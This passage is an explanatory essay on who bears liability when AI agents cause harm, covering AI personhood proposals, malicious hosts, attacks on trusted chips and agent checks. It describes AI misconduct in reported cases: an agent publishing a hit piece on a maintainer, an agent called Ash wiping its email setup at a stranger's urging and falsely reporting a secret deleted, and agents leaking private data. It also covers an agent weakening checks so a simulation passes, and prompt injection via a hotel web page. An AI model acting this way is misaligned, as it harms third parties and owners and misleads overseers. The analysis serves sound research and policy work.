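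Srinivasan expects the problem to grow as agents recruit other companies' agents. Product liability law has rules for a maker that assembles other companies' parts, but they assume somebody chose the parts in advance. The harm may also come from the combination of agents rather than from any one of them. Without good records, a court can't sensibly assign percentages of responsibility.

The usual reply is joint liability, or *joint and several liability* in full. If several parties are liable for the same loss, the victim can recover all of it from any one of them, and that party can then claim the others' shares. The rental firm could collect its whole $900 from Railway, which would then try to get $360 from PocketOS and $270 from Cursor. The companies, which have lawyers and access to the technical records, would still argue about shares, but only after the victim has the money. If their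 claims against each other succeed, each company pays its own share and so still has a reason to take care.

A company with a small share of the responsibility takes on a large risk under this rule. If PocketOS and Cursor both went bankrupt, Railway would owe the whole $900 though it was only 30% responsible. Many American states have restricted joint liability because of this kind of result. Railway may still be better placed than a rental firm to bear the risk, because it can check whom it does business with and spread an occasional loss over all its customers, and a rental firm can't.

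Under joint liability, the rental firm would still have to prove that Railway or one of the others had been careless, broken a contract or sold a defective product. Srinivasan therefore suggests another option, presuming that the maker of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. A victim would then know whom to sue first, though the choice seems arbitrary when the coordinating agent worked perfectly and the fault lay in one of its helper agents.

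Interface would borrow from British law on self-driving cars here too. After a crash, an insurer compensates the victim promptly and then tries to recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent it, such as the manufacturer or the software developer. The victim can claim before anyone has worked out what went wrong because insurance is compulsory, but Bird did not need insurance to send an agent into a gym's booking system.

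## The view that the agent itself should answer

An insurer that pays the victim first can recover its money only if it later finds somebody to claim from. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it might find nobody. An agent earns enough money to pay for its own server, and to the host it looks like any other customer who pays on time. After its owner dies, the agent keeps running for years until it harms someone. Volunteers around the world wrote its code, so there is no obvious maker to sue.

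The owner may also be alive but hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect both situations to become common. They suggest that the law treat such an agent as a person for limited purposes, so that a victim can sue it and a court can punish it or shut it down.

Existing law can deal with part of this problem. A dead owner's property normally passes to heirs, or to the state if there are none, but heirs can't switch off an agent they have never heard of. The host can switch it off once somebody complains. The main gap is money to compensate the people the agent harmed before then.

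### Suing the ship

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, which usually includes owning property, making contracts and appearing in court. Companies are legal persons, but they lack some rights that humans have, such as the right to marry. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of obligations, owed both by the person and to it, which they think a legislature can assign separately. An agent could have a duty to pay for damage and the power to hold money for that purpose, without a right to vote or to go on existing. Nobody would have to decide first whether it was conscious. But it would need what they call an address, a stable name by which a court could identify and reach it.

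The best precedent for this view comes from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad, perhaps behind shell companies in a country whose courts won't help. The law therefore lets the victim sue the ship itself. The authorities arrest it, and if the owner doesn't come to defend it and pay the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and give the victim the proceeds.

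Roman slave owners were easy to find, and the law let them limit their liability for a slave's business dealings. An owner could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and was liable only up to the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues propose a digital version, in which an agent must have registered capital or insurance. They also cite New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017. The river shows how flexible personhood can be, but it received that status mainly for its own protection, so the example offers little help to someone whose server an agent has crashed.

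The ship is a closer match, but it makes a better defendant than an agent because it is worth a lot of money and can be in only one port at a time. An agent's code may be worth nothing to a buyer, and another copy may be running elsewhere when the court seizes the first. An agent that pays its own bills has a bank balance, but if it holds $2,000 and has done $50,000 of damage, the victim will still be $48,000 short.

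### Electronic persons

American legal scholars were already discussing liability for programs in 1992, using the example of a program that manages a trust, investing money for somebody else's benefit. The program takes over more and more of a human trustee's work, until a customer decides to do without the human and save the fee. If the program invests carelessly, it has no money of its own to compensate the trust, but it could carry insurance, perhaps for less than a human would pay. Crime was a harder problem, because insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing and nobody can jail a program. The scholars avoided part of this problem by assuming that the program could not steal, which would be a rash assumption to make about an AI agent after the break-ins of 2026.

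The idea reached politics when the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to study ways of paying for damage caused by robots. Its suggestions included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund for uninsured damage, and a public register where anyone could look up the fund behind a particular robot. The last suggestion was that "in the long run" the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. Members passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, according to the Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017).

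This was more cautious than the phrase "electronic persons" suggests, since the same resolution stated that for now a human, not a robot, must be responsible. It still provoked an open letter from experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics. Euronews (2018) reported that they called the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots. They also warned that the status could conflict with human rights law. UP' Magazine, which counted 220 signatories, quotes their argument that a robot can't be a legal person in the way a company is, because human beings represent and direct a company.

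The argument about companies is good, and it is strongest for an ownerless agent, which has nobody to hire a lawyer or decide whether to settle. Ship arrest avoids part of this difficulty because a court can sell an undefended ship, and a court could similarly empty an undefended agent's account. Letting the agent make contracts and bring lawsuits would be much harder, and a victim who only wants compensation doesn't need the agent to have those powers.

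The European Union did not take the proposal further, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales. The Commission calls legal personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option. It doubts that any current system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but expects the option to become more relevant as the technology improves.

### A register, a fund and a way to enforce them

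A court can't hold an agent responsible unless it can identify the agent. *AI and the Law* points to the rules for English companies, which get limited liability only if they register, disclose their directors and the people who control them, and file annual accounts. Agents with owners would probably need similar rules, while an agent with no owner would need at least an official identity.

The agent would also need money to cover the damage it causes. Suppose there are 100,000 registered agents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of doing $20,000 of damage. Requiring each to keep $20,000 in reserve would tie up $2 billion to cover about $2 million of damage a year. Insurance could cover the same damage for a little over $20 per agent a year, but after the owner's death only the agent could pay the premium, out of its earnings. The insurer would also need to know how often agents of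 that kind cause damage.

Enforcement is the hardest part. People sometimes close a company to escape its debts and open another just like it. An agent could escape its debts far more easily, by copying itself to a new host and obtaining new credentials. Leibo and colleagues respond by proposing that a court could revoke an agent's registration. Banks, hosts and model makers would refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, much as medieval courts could declare someone an outlaw and withdraw the law's protection. New agents from an operator with a bad record might have to start on probation.

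They expect the makers of the underlying models to be useful gatekeepers, because these models are expensive to train and come from a few known companies. That could work for an agent that has to call one of those companies' servers for every step. It wouldn't stop an agent that runs on an open-weight model on a private computer or with a host in a country that ignores the register.

### An agent that nobody claimed

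In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Nobody knew whose agent it was. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected the proposal. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a public rebuttal and asked for help analysing the agent's public activity. The results appear in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. This pattern was fairly good evidence that a program was acting without much supervision, but it didn't identify the owner. Shambaugh then asked everyone running an agent on OpenClaw, the software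 Andrew Bird had used, to check whether this one was theirs. The owner could stay anonymous, but had to prove ownership by posting a secret code from one of the agent's accounts.

Somebody came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reported. The owner had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything it did. The owner denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported comments from other people, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

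Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had acted without the owner's instruction or approval, 20% likely that the owner had directed or approved the attack, and 5% likely that the supposed agent was a person. The agent kept running for six days after the post. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down and asked GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, to preserve the agent's account as a record. The account was soon inactive, according to The Shamblog, though the post doesn't identify who stopped it.

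The agent MJ Rathbun had an owner who could have switched it off at any time. Shambaugh got an explanation, but not the name of anyone he could sue. If the agent had been registered as a legal person with $10,000 of insurance, he could have claimed against that without knowing who owned it. But an owner who wanted to stay hidden would probably not have registered it unless GitHub or the model makers had required it.

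If hosts can insist on registration, they can also insist on a named human owner. Shambaugh recommends this simpler rule, under which operators are liable for their agents and platforms must make ownership traceable. Leibo and colleagues consider a similar rule and find it insufficient, partly because the named owner may later die or disappear. Yearly renewal, as with car registration, would address many such cases, since hosts could stop any agent whose registration had lapsed.

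Stopping an agent is a poor answer when other people depend on it. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that settles disputes and is so trusted that people keep using it after its owner is gone. Switching it off overnight might do more harm than leaving it on. A court could appoint a guardian to run it, with a fund to pay for its mistakes. Limited personhood seems more useful for this kind of agent than for one like MJ Rathbun.

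### Agents built to go bankrupt

Suppose a company could earn $1 million a year from an agent that has a 10% chance each year of doing $20 million of damage. The average damage is $2 million a year, so a company that had to pay for it would leave the agent switched off. Now suppose the agent is a legal person with $100,000 in its account and nobody else is liable. The company can lose only the $100,000 and the agent's future earnings, so it runs the agent, and strangers bear nearly all the damage.

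*AI and the Law* lists such "liability shields" among the reasons against personhood. Something similar happened in the 1980s with the International Tin Council, an organisation with its own legal personality through which a group of governments traded in tin. When the price of tin collapsed and the Council could not pay its debts, the English courts refused to let its creditors recover the money from the member governments. California has barred owners and makers from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, but they would hardly need that argument if the law made the agent the only responsible party.

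A legislature could avoid this by adding the agent's liability to everyone else's. Leibo and colleagues would still pursue the operator where a court can find one. This removes most of the danger, but it also removes a benefit listed in *AI and the Law*, that developers might innovate more if the agent's liability were separate from theirs. Where an owner is available to buy insurance, the victim gets the same money whether the policy is in the owner's name or the agent's.

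The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, opposes personhood for AI altogether. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) recommends treating AI as a tool and reaffirming ordinary product liability. That would keep companies that sell agents liable, but it would do little about an agent that somebody built from free software and then abandoned.

### Nothing to lose

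People who handle dangerous equipment know that they could lose their jobs, their professional standing or their freedom if they make a reckless decision. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that an AI agent faces no comparable pressure when it chooses what to do, and that the consequences of its choice fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

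In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but either change might hide a real error. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk their career. The agent may predict that the change will hide the error and still make it, if its task rewards finishing. Engineers can retrain the agent or shut it down afterwards, but DeBardeleben regards this as repair, because the agent had no future of its own at stake when it acted.

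The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that suing agents will make them careful, but a much smaller one for compensation, because a $20,000 insurance policy pays the victim whether or not the agent has anything to lose.

Leibo and colleagues think sanctions can be worthwhile even if the agent feels nothing. Revoking a registration takes a faulty agent out of operation, and a penalty can provide feedback for correcting it. They also cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that penalties can deter an agent that owns property because, like a company, it has something to lose. This argument seems to fit the self-funding agent best. If that agent plans ahead to keep its server running, a fine that threatens its ability to pay the bill should affect its plans.

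DeBardeleben accepts that this could work in principle, but notes that most systems in use today have no lasting preferences about their own future. Giving them such preferences could also backfire, because an agent with a strong interest in staying in operation would have a reason to hide its mistakes, resist being shut down, or copy itself somewhere the court can't reach. The threat of punishment would make it safer only if the authorities could reliably catch it, which is doubtful because agents are easy to copy.

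DeBardeleben would keep organisations liable and have them build checks into the system before the agent acts, so that the process that proposes an action is never the only one that approves and audits it. This is sensible advice for a laboratory or a company, but an agent whose owner has died has nobody to set up those checks unless the owner did so in advance or the host requires them.

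## Can the owner control an agent on a machine it does not run?

DeBardeleben's checks protect people only if the host machine runs the checks properly. An agent that travels to someone else's server takes its checks with it, and whoever controls the server can skip them.

The case for holding the owner responsible assumes that the agent does roughly what its owner sent it to do. Suppose the consultant's inspection agent visits one client, somebody there changes a line of its code, and the agent then deletes files at the next client. The consultant was careless if they could easily have prevented the change. But if nobody could have prevented it, the consultant's only mistake was sending an agent there at all, and the case for making the first client pay is much stronger.

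People can also redirect today's AI agents without touching the code, by writing something the agents will read. The owner's defences against this are quite different.

### What a host can do to a visiting agent

*A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) uses the example of an agent that buys flowers. The agent carries electronic money, gets a price from each shop on a list, records the cheapest, buys there and returns home with the change. A *malicious host* is a party that can run someone else's agent and tries to attack it. A computer has to read a program's instructions to run them, so the host can normally see everything the agent carries, including the money.

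| What the host does | What it could mean for the flower agent |
|---|---|
| Reads | Copies the electronic money and spends it first |
| Alters | Replaces the name of the cheapest shop with the host's favourite |
| Replays | Runs the purchase three times, so the owner gets three bouquets |
| Misinforms | Reports that the next shop has closed |
| Delays | Holds the agent until a rival's offer expires |
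| Kills | Ends the program and doesn't tell the owner |

Hohl points out that a host can alter an agent's result without altering its code. When the agent checks whether a price is lower than the best so far, the host can make the answer yes whatever the price is. Anyone who inspected the code afterwards would find it unchanged.

He defines an attack as any difference between what a host does and what a properly working host would do. An honest host with a bug therefore counts as an attacker. That makes sense for an engineer, since the owner loses the money either way, but a court would want to know whether the host had a bug or cheated on purpose.

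Jansen and Karygiannis concluded that an agent can't prevent its host from misbehaving, although it may be able to detect misbehavior. The simplest precaution is to send the agent only to hosts that the owner trusts. But Hohl notes that trust depends on the task. For example, few people would want to rely on even a respectable airline's computer to compare its fares with a rival's.

### Scrambling, logging and voting

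Hohl's own proposal was the *time-limited black box*. Software rewrites the agent into a form that does the same work but is very hard to follow, and sets a time after which the agent and its money are no longer valid. If a thief needs a day to find the money in the scrambled code but it expires after an hour, the stolen money is worthless.

Nobody knows how to calculate how long scrambled code will stay safe. Hohl admitted that he didn't know whether this could be calculated, or whether any scrambling was hard enough, and better tools for analysing code would shorten the safe period. The method also suits only secrets that can expire quickly, so it can't protect a credit card number that is valid for four years. Endsuleit and Mie (2002), in *Protecting Co-operating Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, cite a 2001 proof that no general method can turn every program into a perfect black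 box. The proof rules out permanent scrambling that would work for any agent, but not scrambling that lasts an hour.

Giovanni Vigna proposed *execution traces*, which are logs that let the owner check the host's work. The host records each instruction it carries out and any information that came from outside the agent. It then signs a short fingerprint of the log and passes this to the next host, so it can't rewrite the log later. If the owner becomes suspicious, they ask for the full log and run the agent again on their own machine with the same inputs. If the host had changed the name of the cheapest shop, the owner would find out because the second run would give a different name.

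Comparing a second run with the first would not catch a host that lied about the inputs. If the host told the agent that the next shop had closed, the log would record that, and the two runs would match. The host could also read the agent's secrets without leaving a trace in the log. And an owner who never becomes suspicious will not ask for the log.

Hohl's 1999 protocol makes each host check the previous host's work, so checks no longer depend on someone suspecting a host. This roughly doubles the work of running the agent, and two consecutive hosts can still cheat together. The checking host also sees whatever information the previous host gave the agent.

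Another approach is to send several copies of an agent to different hosts and accept the result that most of them return. With five hosts, two can cheat without changing the outcome. But the hosts need the same data and different owners. This could work for a long calculation, but not for buying an airline seat, because each airline has its own fares and even honest hosts would return different results.

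Endsuleit and Mie go further and keep secrets from the individual hosts by using *secure multi-party computation*, in which several computers together calculate a result from inputs that none of them can read. In a simple version, the owner splits a secret budget of $40 into three random-looking shares, 17, 61 and −38, and gives one to each agent. Any two shares reveal nothing useful without the third. If a second secret of $25 is split into 10, −4 and 19, the hosts each add their two shares and get 27, 57 and −19. The results add up to 65, the correct total, though no host has had access to the 40 or the 25.

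The actual scheme stores the secrets redundantly, so the group can replace an agent that a host has destroyed. It also renews the shares regularly, because a malicious host could otherwise collect enough of them as agents moved around. More than two thirds of the hosts must be honest at any time, so with ten agents on ten hosts, at most three hosts can be malicious.

That assumption is reasonable for ten unrelated organisations but poor for ten servers rented from the same cloud company, which could read all the shares at once. The agents also have to exchange many messages, which reduces the saving in network traffic that made people want mobile agents.

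### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin showed that some of an agent's calculations can stay secret from the host that runs them, even without special hardware. Most researchers in the 1990s believed that such hardware was necessary.

The method needs *additively homomorphic encryption*. This lets anyone who has E(a) and E(b), the encrypted forms of two numbers, compute E(a + b), the encrypted form of their sum, without decrypting either number.

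Suppose a flower buyer uses the formula f(x) = 3x + 5 to decide how much to offer for x crates, and wants to keep the formula secret from the sellers. The host is a seller with four crates.

1. The buyer encrypts the 3 and the 5, puts E(3) and E(5) in the agent, and keeps the decryption key at home.
2. The host adds four copies of E(3) together, which gives E(12).
3. It adds E(5), which gives E(17).
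4. The agent takes E(17) home, and the buyer decrypts it and gets 17, which is 3 × 4 + 5.

The host did all the arithmetic and never saw the 3, the 5 or the 17. It knows only its own x and the general form of the formula. The encryption also has to include randomness, so that the same number looks different each time it is encrypted. Otherwise the host could encrypt 1, 2, 3 and so on until it found a match.

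This hides the formula, but the host can still refuse to do the calculation or lie about x. If it has four crates and says two, the buyer receives E(11), decrypts it and can't tell that the answer should have been 17. With most schemes of this type anyone can encrypt a number, so the host could also skip the calculation and send back E(1,000).

The host can also run the agent repeatedly, which is harmless as long as the host can't read the results. But a buyer who wants the agent to make an offer on the spot has to let the host see the answer. A seller who tries x = 1 and sees 8, then x = 2 and sees 11, knows the whole formula, which is a fixed 5 plus 3 per crate. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* argues that if the host is to receive any of the output, protecting the code requires at least some trust in a third party. It proposes an independent online service that helps with the calculation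 without learning anything about it.

Sander and Tschudin's method worked only for fairly simple formulas. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry removed that limit by showing how to do any calculation on encrypted numbers, though this takes far more computing than working on unencrypted ones. Even so, the host can still refuse to run the agent, lie, or start it again.

The same idea is more useful for limiting what a host can make an agent sign. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, describe a version based on RSA, a common signature method. The owner has a secret signing key d and a public number n, and signs a message m by calculating m^d mod n, the remainder when m^d is divided by n. Instead of giving the agent d, the owner does the following:

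- turns their name and conditions, such as "one seat, at most $400", into a number h;
- signs it, giving k = h^d mod n;
- sends the agent out with h and k.

The host turns its offer into a number x and calculates h^x and k^x. Since k^x equals (h^x)^d, it is a valid signature on h^x. The host has produced the owner's signature without having the key. The owner's conditions are built into whatever the host signs, so a contract for a $900 seat would visibly break them.

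The airline can still charge $399 for a seat that it sells to everyone else for $250, but the owner's loss now has a limit, which the other methods don't provide. Claessens and colleagues also discuss simpler ways to limit the loss, such as giving the agent a little electronic cash or a key that expires soon. They compare this to sending a child to the shop with a small wallet instead of a credit card. Jansen and Karygiannis suggest an agent that only looks for offers, while a program on the owner's computer makes the purchase. *Secure Mobile Agents with Designated Hosts* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2009) proposes that the owner name the hosts that may deal with the agent in a signed token.

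### Trusted chips

In 1999, Hohl saw little chance of a hardware solution, because no manufacturer made suitable devices and no commercial application needed them. Intel and AMD now sell server processors with features, called TDX and SEV-SNP respectively, that encrypt the memory of a customer's virtual machine, the simulated computer that the customer rents. The encryption is meant to keep even the cloud company's own software from reading that memory.

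The owner still has to know that a distant machine has such a chip and is running the right program. *Remote attestation* gives the owner signed evidence that the machine ran the code they wanted (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The chip produces a statement of what it is running and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. The owner's computer checks the signature, and only then sends the agent's passwords and money.

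If this worked perfectly, it would prevent reading and altering, the two problems that most of the software methods failed to solve. Recent research suggests that it works much less well when the host itself is the attacker.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. Their paper, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), describes a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the data going past. The data is encrypted, but the targeted processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way, so patterns repeat. The researchers recorded these patterns while Intel's own software was signing something, compared them with a dictionary they had built, and worked out the secret key.

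With that key they could sign a false attestation for any computer. They ran programs with no protection while the attestations showed that everything was secure, and in one case they passed off an attestation from a different machine's Nvidia chip as their own. AMD's processors were vulnerable to a related attack. The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000.

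Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company regards such physical attacks as out of scope, so its product does not promise to stop them. Chuang and colleagues report that an update can't fix the memory encryption in Intel's existing processors. They recommend that customers check where a machine is, or accept only specific processors they know are in secure buildings.

This is sensible advice for someone who rents from a large cloud company and worries about a dishonest technician or another customer, but it doesn't help an owner whose agent runs on a stranger's server, because the stranger has physical access to the machine.

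The attacks have improved since then. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheap device that makes a computer fail to save new data to memory. The processor then reads the old data, which decrypts correctly, and detects no error. The researchers used the device to forge attestations on Intel machines. In principle, a host could also use it to keep an agent from recording that it had already spent its money. The device takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier devices were easier to notice because they had to slow the machine down.

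Some attacks need no equipment. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one that uses only the host's software to misdirect the messages AMD's security processor sends while setting up the memory protections. The setup appears to succeed but leaves important protections off, so the host can read and change the customer's memory or forge an attestation. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported both Mior and a second attack, Skyfall, which recovers protected data that AMD processors leave behind in their fastest memory.

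Software flaws are usually easier to repair. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities, one of which let a host completely take over a protected machine while moving it to another computer. Intel sent customers fixes for all five before the report came out and planned a way for them to check whether a given host had installed the fixes.

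Even a genuine attestation may not protect the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into an attack that makes the owner's computer check a legitimate server and then send its encrypted data to a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

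The cost of robbing an agent gives its owner limited protection. A host won't spend $1,000 on equipment to rob one agent carrying $50. But if 1,000 such agents visit each year, the host can take $50,000 with the same equipment. Giving each agent a small wallet therefore limits each owner's loss but doesn't make the theft unprofitable.

Even a flawless chip would leave half of the attacks in the table possible. The host could switch the machine off or delay the agent's messages. It could also lie to the agent, for example by telling it that the next shop had closed, because the chip can prove only which program is running, not whether the information given to the program is true.

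### Redirecting an agent with words

The flower agent could do only a few things with false information, the worst of which was to buy from the wrong shop. An AI agent takes its instructions in ordinary language, so false information can also give it a new task.

*Prompt injection* is text placed where an AI agent will read it, written to make the agent follow someone other than its owner. It works because the language model inside the agent receives the owner's request, the maker's standing instructions and any web page the agent opens together as text. The model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from material it should only read. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page tells AI assistants to forward the guest's recent emails to an address "to confirm the booking". A person would see that this has nothing to do with comparing hotels. The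 model will usually detect this too, but nothing in the way it receives the text guarantees that it will.

None of the defences against malicious hosts helps here, because the hotel hasn't altered the agent's code and the agent may be running on the traveller's own laptop. A trusted chip would correctly certify that the right program was running, even while that program was sending the traveller's emails to a stranger.

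In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested what happens when people other than the owner talk to an agent. They set up AI agents on OpenClaw, which Andrew Bird had also used. Of the six agents they name, four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a rented virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and several failed attempts.

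In the first case, a researcher called Natalie, who was not the owner, told an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash let slip that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but Natalie kept pressing, and it eventually mentioned that it could reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She agreed, then confirmed when Ash asked her to, and Ash wiped the email setup on its machine.

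Chris, the owner, had to reinstall it by hand. The reset had not deleted the email, which was still in the account on the provider's website, although Ash had reported that the secret was gone. The next day Ash wrote a public post presenting the episode as proof that it could refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures".

The confirmation step is the most worrying part. Ash asked a human before doing something drastic, as safety advice usually recommends, but it asked the person who wanted the damage. A rule that agents must get approval protects the owner only if the agent can tell who the owner is and ignores approval from anyone else.

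In another attack on Ash that the paper describes, a researcher called Aditya, also not its owner, said that time was running out and asked for a list of all emails since the day before, specifying the columns he wanted. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines, mostly for emails that had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it sent him nine emails between other people. Aditya got all this by telling a plausible story, without breaking a password or exploiting a bug.

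The wording of a request affected whether an agent called Jarvis disclosed private information. The researchers planted a fictional owner's bank details and US social security number in the agent's mailbox. Jarvis refused when someone asked for the social security number itself, but when the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number and bank details included.

The agents refused most requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to hand over their configuration files. A prompt injection broadcast to the agents also failed, as did a request to help fake an email's sender. One agent, Doug, refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for a stranger, but gave away the owner's private email address while doing so.

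These failures may not be typical. Shapira and colleagues set out to learn whether they were possible, and did not measure how often they happen. The software was at an early stage, and the owners had given the agents broad permissions. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite the files that contained their own standing instructions. Letting agents rewrite those files is especially risky, because a stranger who persuades an agent to change them may influence everything it does afterwards.

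Chris couldn't have known what Natalie would say to Ash, but an owner can decide whether to give an agent that answers strangers permission to wipe an email account. In this case, a tool for deleting a single email might have helped more than a stricter rule, because Ash would have had less reason to reset everything.

### Secured, detected or hoped for

Before sending out an agent, owners can limit its spending, give it keys that expire, restrict which hosts it visits, and leave the final purchase to a program on their own machine. These measures are old and take little effort, and they work against both dishonest hosts and misleading web pages. An owner's failure to take them is the best reason to hold that owner responsible for what happens next.

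Spending limits mainly protect the owner. An agent with $50 in its wallet can't lose more than $50 of the owner's money, but it can still do $50,000 of damage to a stranger if somebody redirects it. The risk to strangers comes from the agent's permissions to send, delete or change things.

Owners can detect some tampering afterwards. A signature shows whether somebody changed the agent's code, and a log or a second copy of the agent can show that a host got a calculation wrong. If the owner checks, this evidence helps them hold the host responsible.

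An owner can't make a host tell the truth, run the agent promptly or keep it running, and can't be sure that a host that controls the hardware isn't reading everything. Nor can an owner be sure that an AI agent will ignore a stranger's persuasive instructions. An owner who has limited the agent sensibly has a strong argument that the host should pay for tampering and that whoever wrote the text should pay for a prompt injection. The writer will often be impossible to find, which leaves the model's maker, who can at least train it to resist the next attempt.

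Better chips would change part of this. The physical attacks rely on memory encryption that encrypts the same data the same way each time and doesn't detect when old data has replaced new. If manufacturers fixed both weaknesses, and the new chips withstood several years of attacks by researchers with full access to the hardware, an owner could reasonably rely on a stranger's machine to protect a secret. An owner who didn't ask for an attestation would then start to look careless.

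The most useful evidence on prompt injection would be how often attacks succeed against an agent in its normal setup when attackers have time to study it and try again. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 such attempts a year. If one in a million succeeds, its owner can expect a successful attack about once in a thousand years, and calling the owner careless for trusting the agent would be harsh. If one in a hundred succeeds, attackers will redirect the agent about ten times a year, and an owner who knows this and still lets it delete things has little excuse.

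## Can the host control an agent it did not write?

A host can stop any program on its machine, but first it has to notice that something is wrong. It would be unfair to make a host pay for damage that it could neither have detected nor stopped, so the case for holding hosts responsible depends on how well they can check a visiting agent. If an easy check would have shown the consultant's client that the inspection agent was dangerous, the client shares the blame for the broken server because it didn't run the check. If the agent would have passed every available check, the consultant or the developers should bear the loss.

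In the 1990s, researchers developed several checks for visiting code, and hosts still use some of them. These checks are much less effective on the written instructions that outsiders now supply to AI agents.

### Signatures and state

The simplest check is a digital signature. The maker signs the agent's code, and the owner signs the code together with any other parts that won't change during the journey. Farmer and colleagues listed this among the easy problems because existing methods already solved it. A host that checks the signatures knows who wrote the agent, who sent it, and that nobody has changed the code since. It can then refuse agents from strangers, and it knows whom to complain to. But a signature doesn't show that the code is any good, and the consultant's agent could have carried two valid signatures and still damaged the server.

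Signatures also can't cover what an agent learns on the way, because nobody knows that in advance. In the airline example, the first airline could change the number of seats stored in the agent from two to 100. The agent then reserves 100 seats on the second airline's cheaper flight, and later customers find that flight full and book with the first airline. This harms the second airline, even though the agent arrived with its code intact and its maker and owner did nothing wrong.

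Farmer and colleagues also describe an agent that collects information about the programs running on a suspect computer and takes it back to a trusted one. Whoever controls the suspect computer can swap the two addresses in the agent's memory and send the agent back. The agent then collects information about the trusted computer and delivers it to the attacker.

They proposed *state appraisal* to counter such attacks. The maker and the owner each write a small function that tests whether the agent's current state makes sense, and they sign these functions along with the code. When the agent arrives, the host runs the functions and uses the results to decide which permissions to grant. An agent that should be booking two seats but now has 100 in its memory would get no permission to book.

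State appraisal catches only the changes that somebody thought to test for. If the second airline raises the first airline's stored fare from $250 to $310, the agent will probably pass, since $310 is an ordinary fare. Jansen and Karygiannis made a similar point about subtle changes. State appraisal also offers little protection against a dishonest maker or owner, since they supply the functions and can write one that approves everything.

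### Limits and walls

Once an agent is running, the host can limit how much processor time, memory and network traffic it uses. This keeps one agent from using up the whole machine. These limits do little to prevent damage that takes few resources, such as the single request that deleted PocketOS's database. Farmer and colleagues point out that a host can't reliably tell an agent from its clone. An agent could therefore get around a limit by copying itself, unless the host limits the combined use of all of one owner's agents.

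A *sandbox* is an environment that limits what a program can access. The host has to decide what the program should be able to access, but not whether the program is good. If the client had let the inspection agent read the server's settings but not write anything, a bug in the agent could not have deleted the client's files.

Sandboxes sometimes fail, as OpenAI found in 2026 when its models escaped an isolated test environment. But even a perfect sandbox has to let the agent do its job. If an airline lets agents make bookings, its sandbox won't distinguish a booking the customer wanted from one a rival put into the agent's memory.

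### Code that comes with a proof

*Proof-carrying code*, described in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), gives the host a much stronger guarantee. The host publishes a safety policy that states precisely what visiting code may do. The maker sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The host checks the proof and runs the program only if it is valid.

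In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula describes a scanner on the host's machine that goes through the program. Whenever it reaches an instruction that could break the policy, such as one that writes to memory, it works out what must be true for that instruction to be safe. A second program then looks for a proof of this in the package. The host doesn't have to trust the program's maker or even know who made it. If somebody changes the code on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the changed program is still safe.

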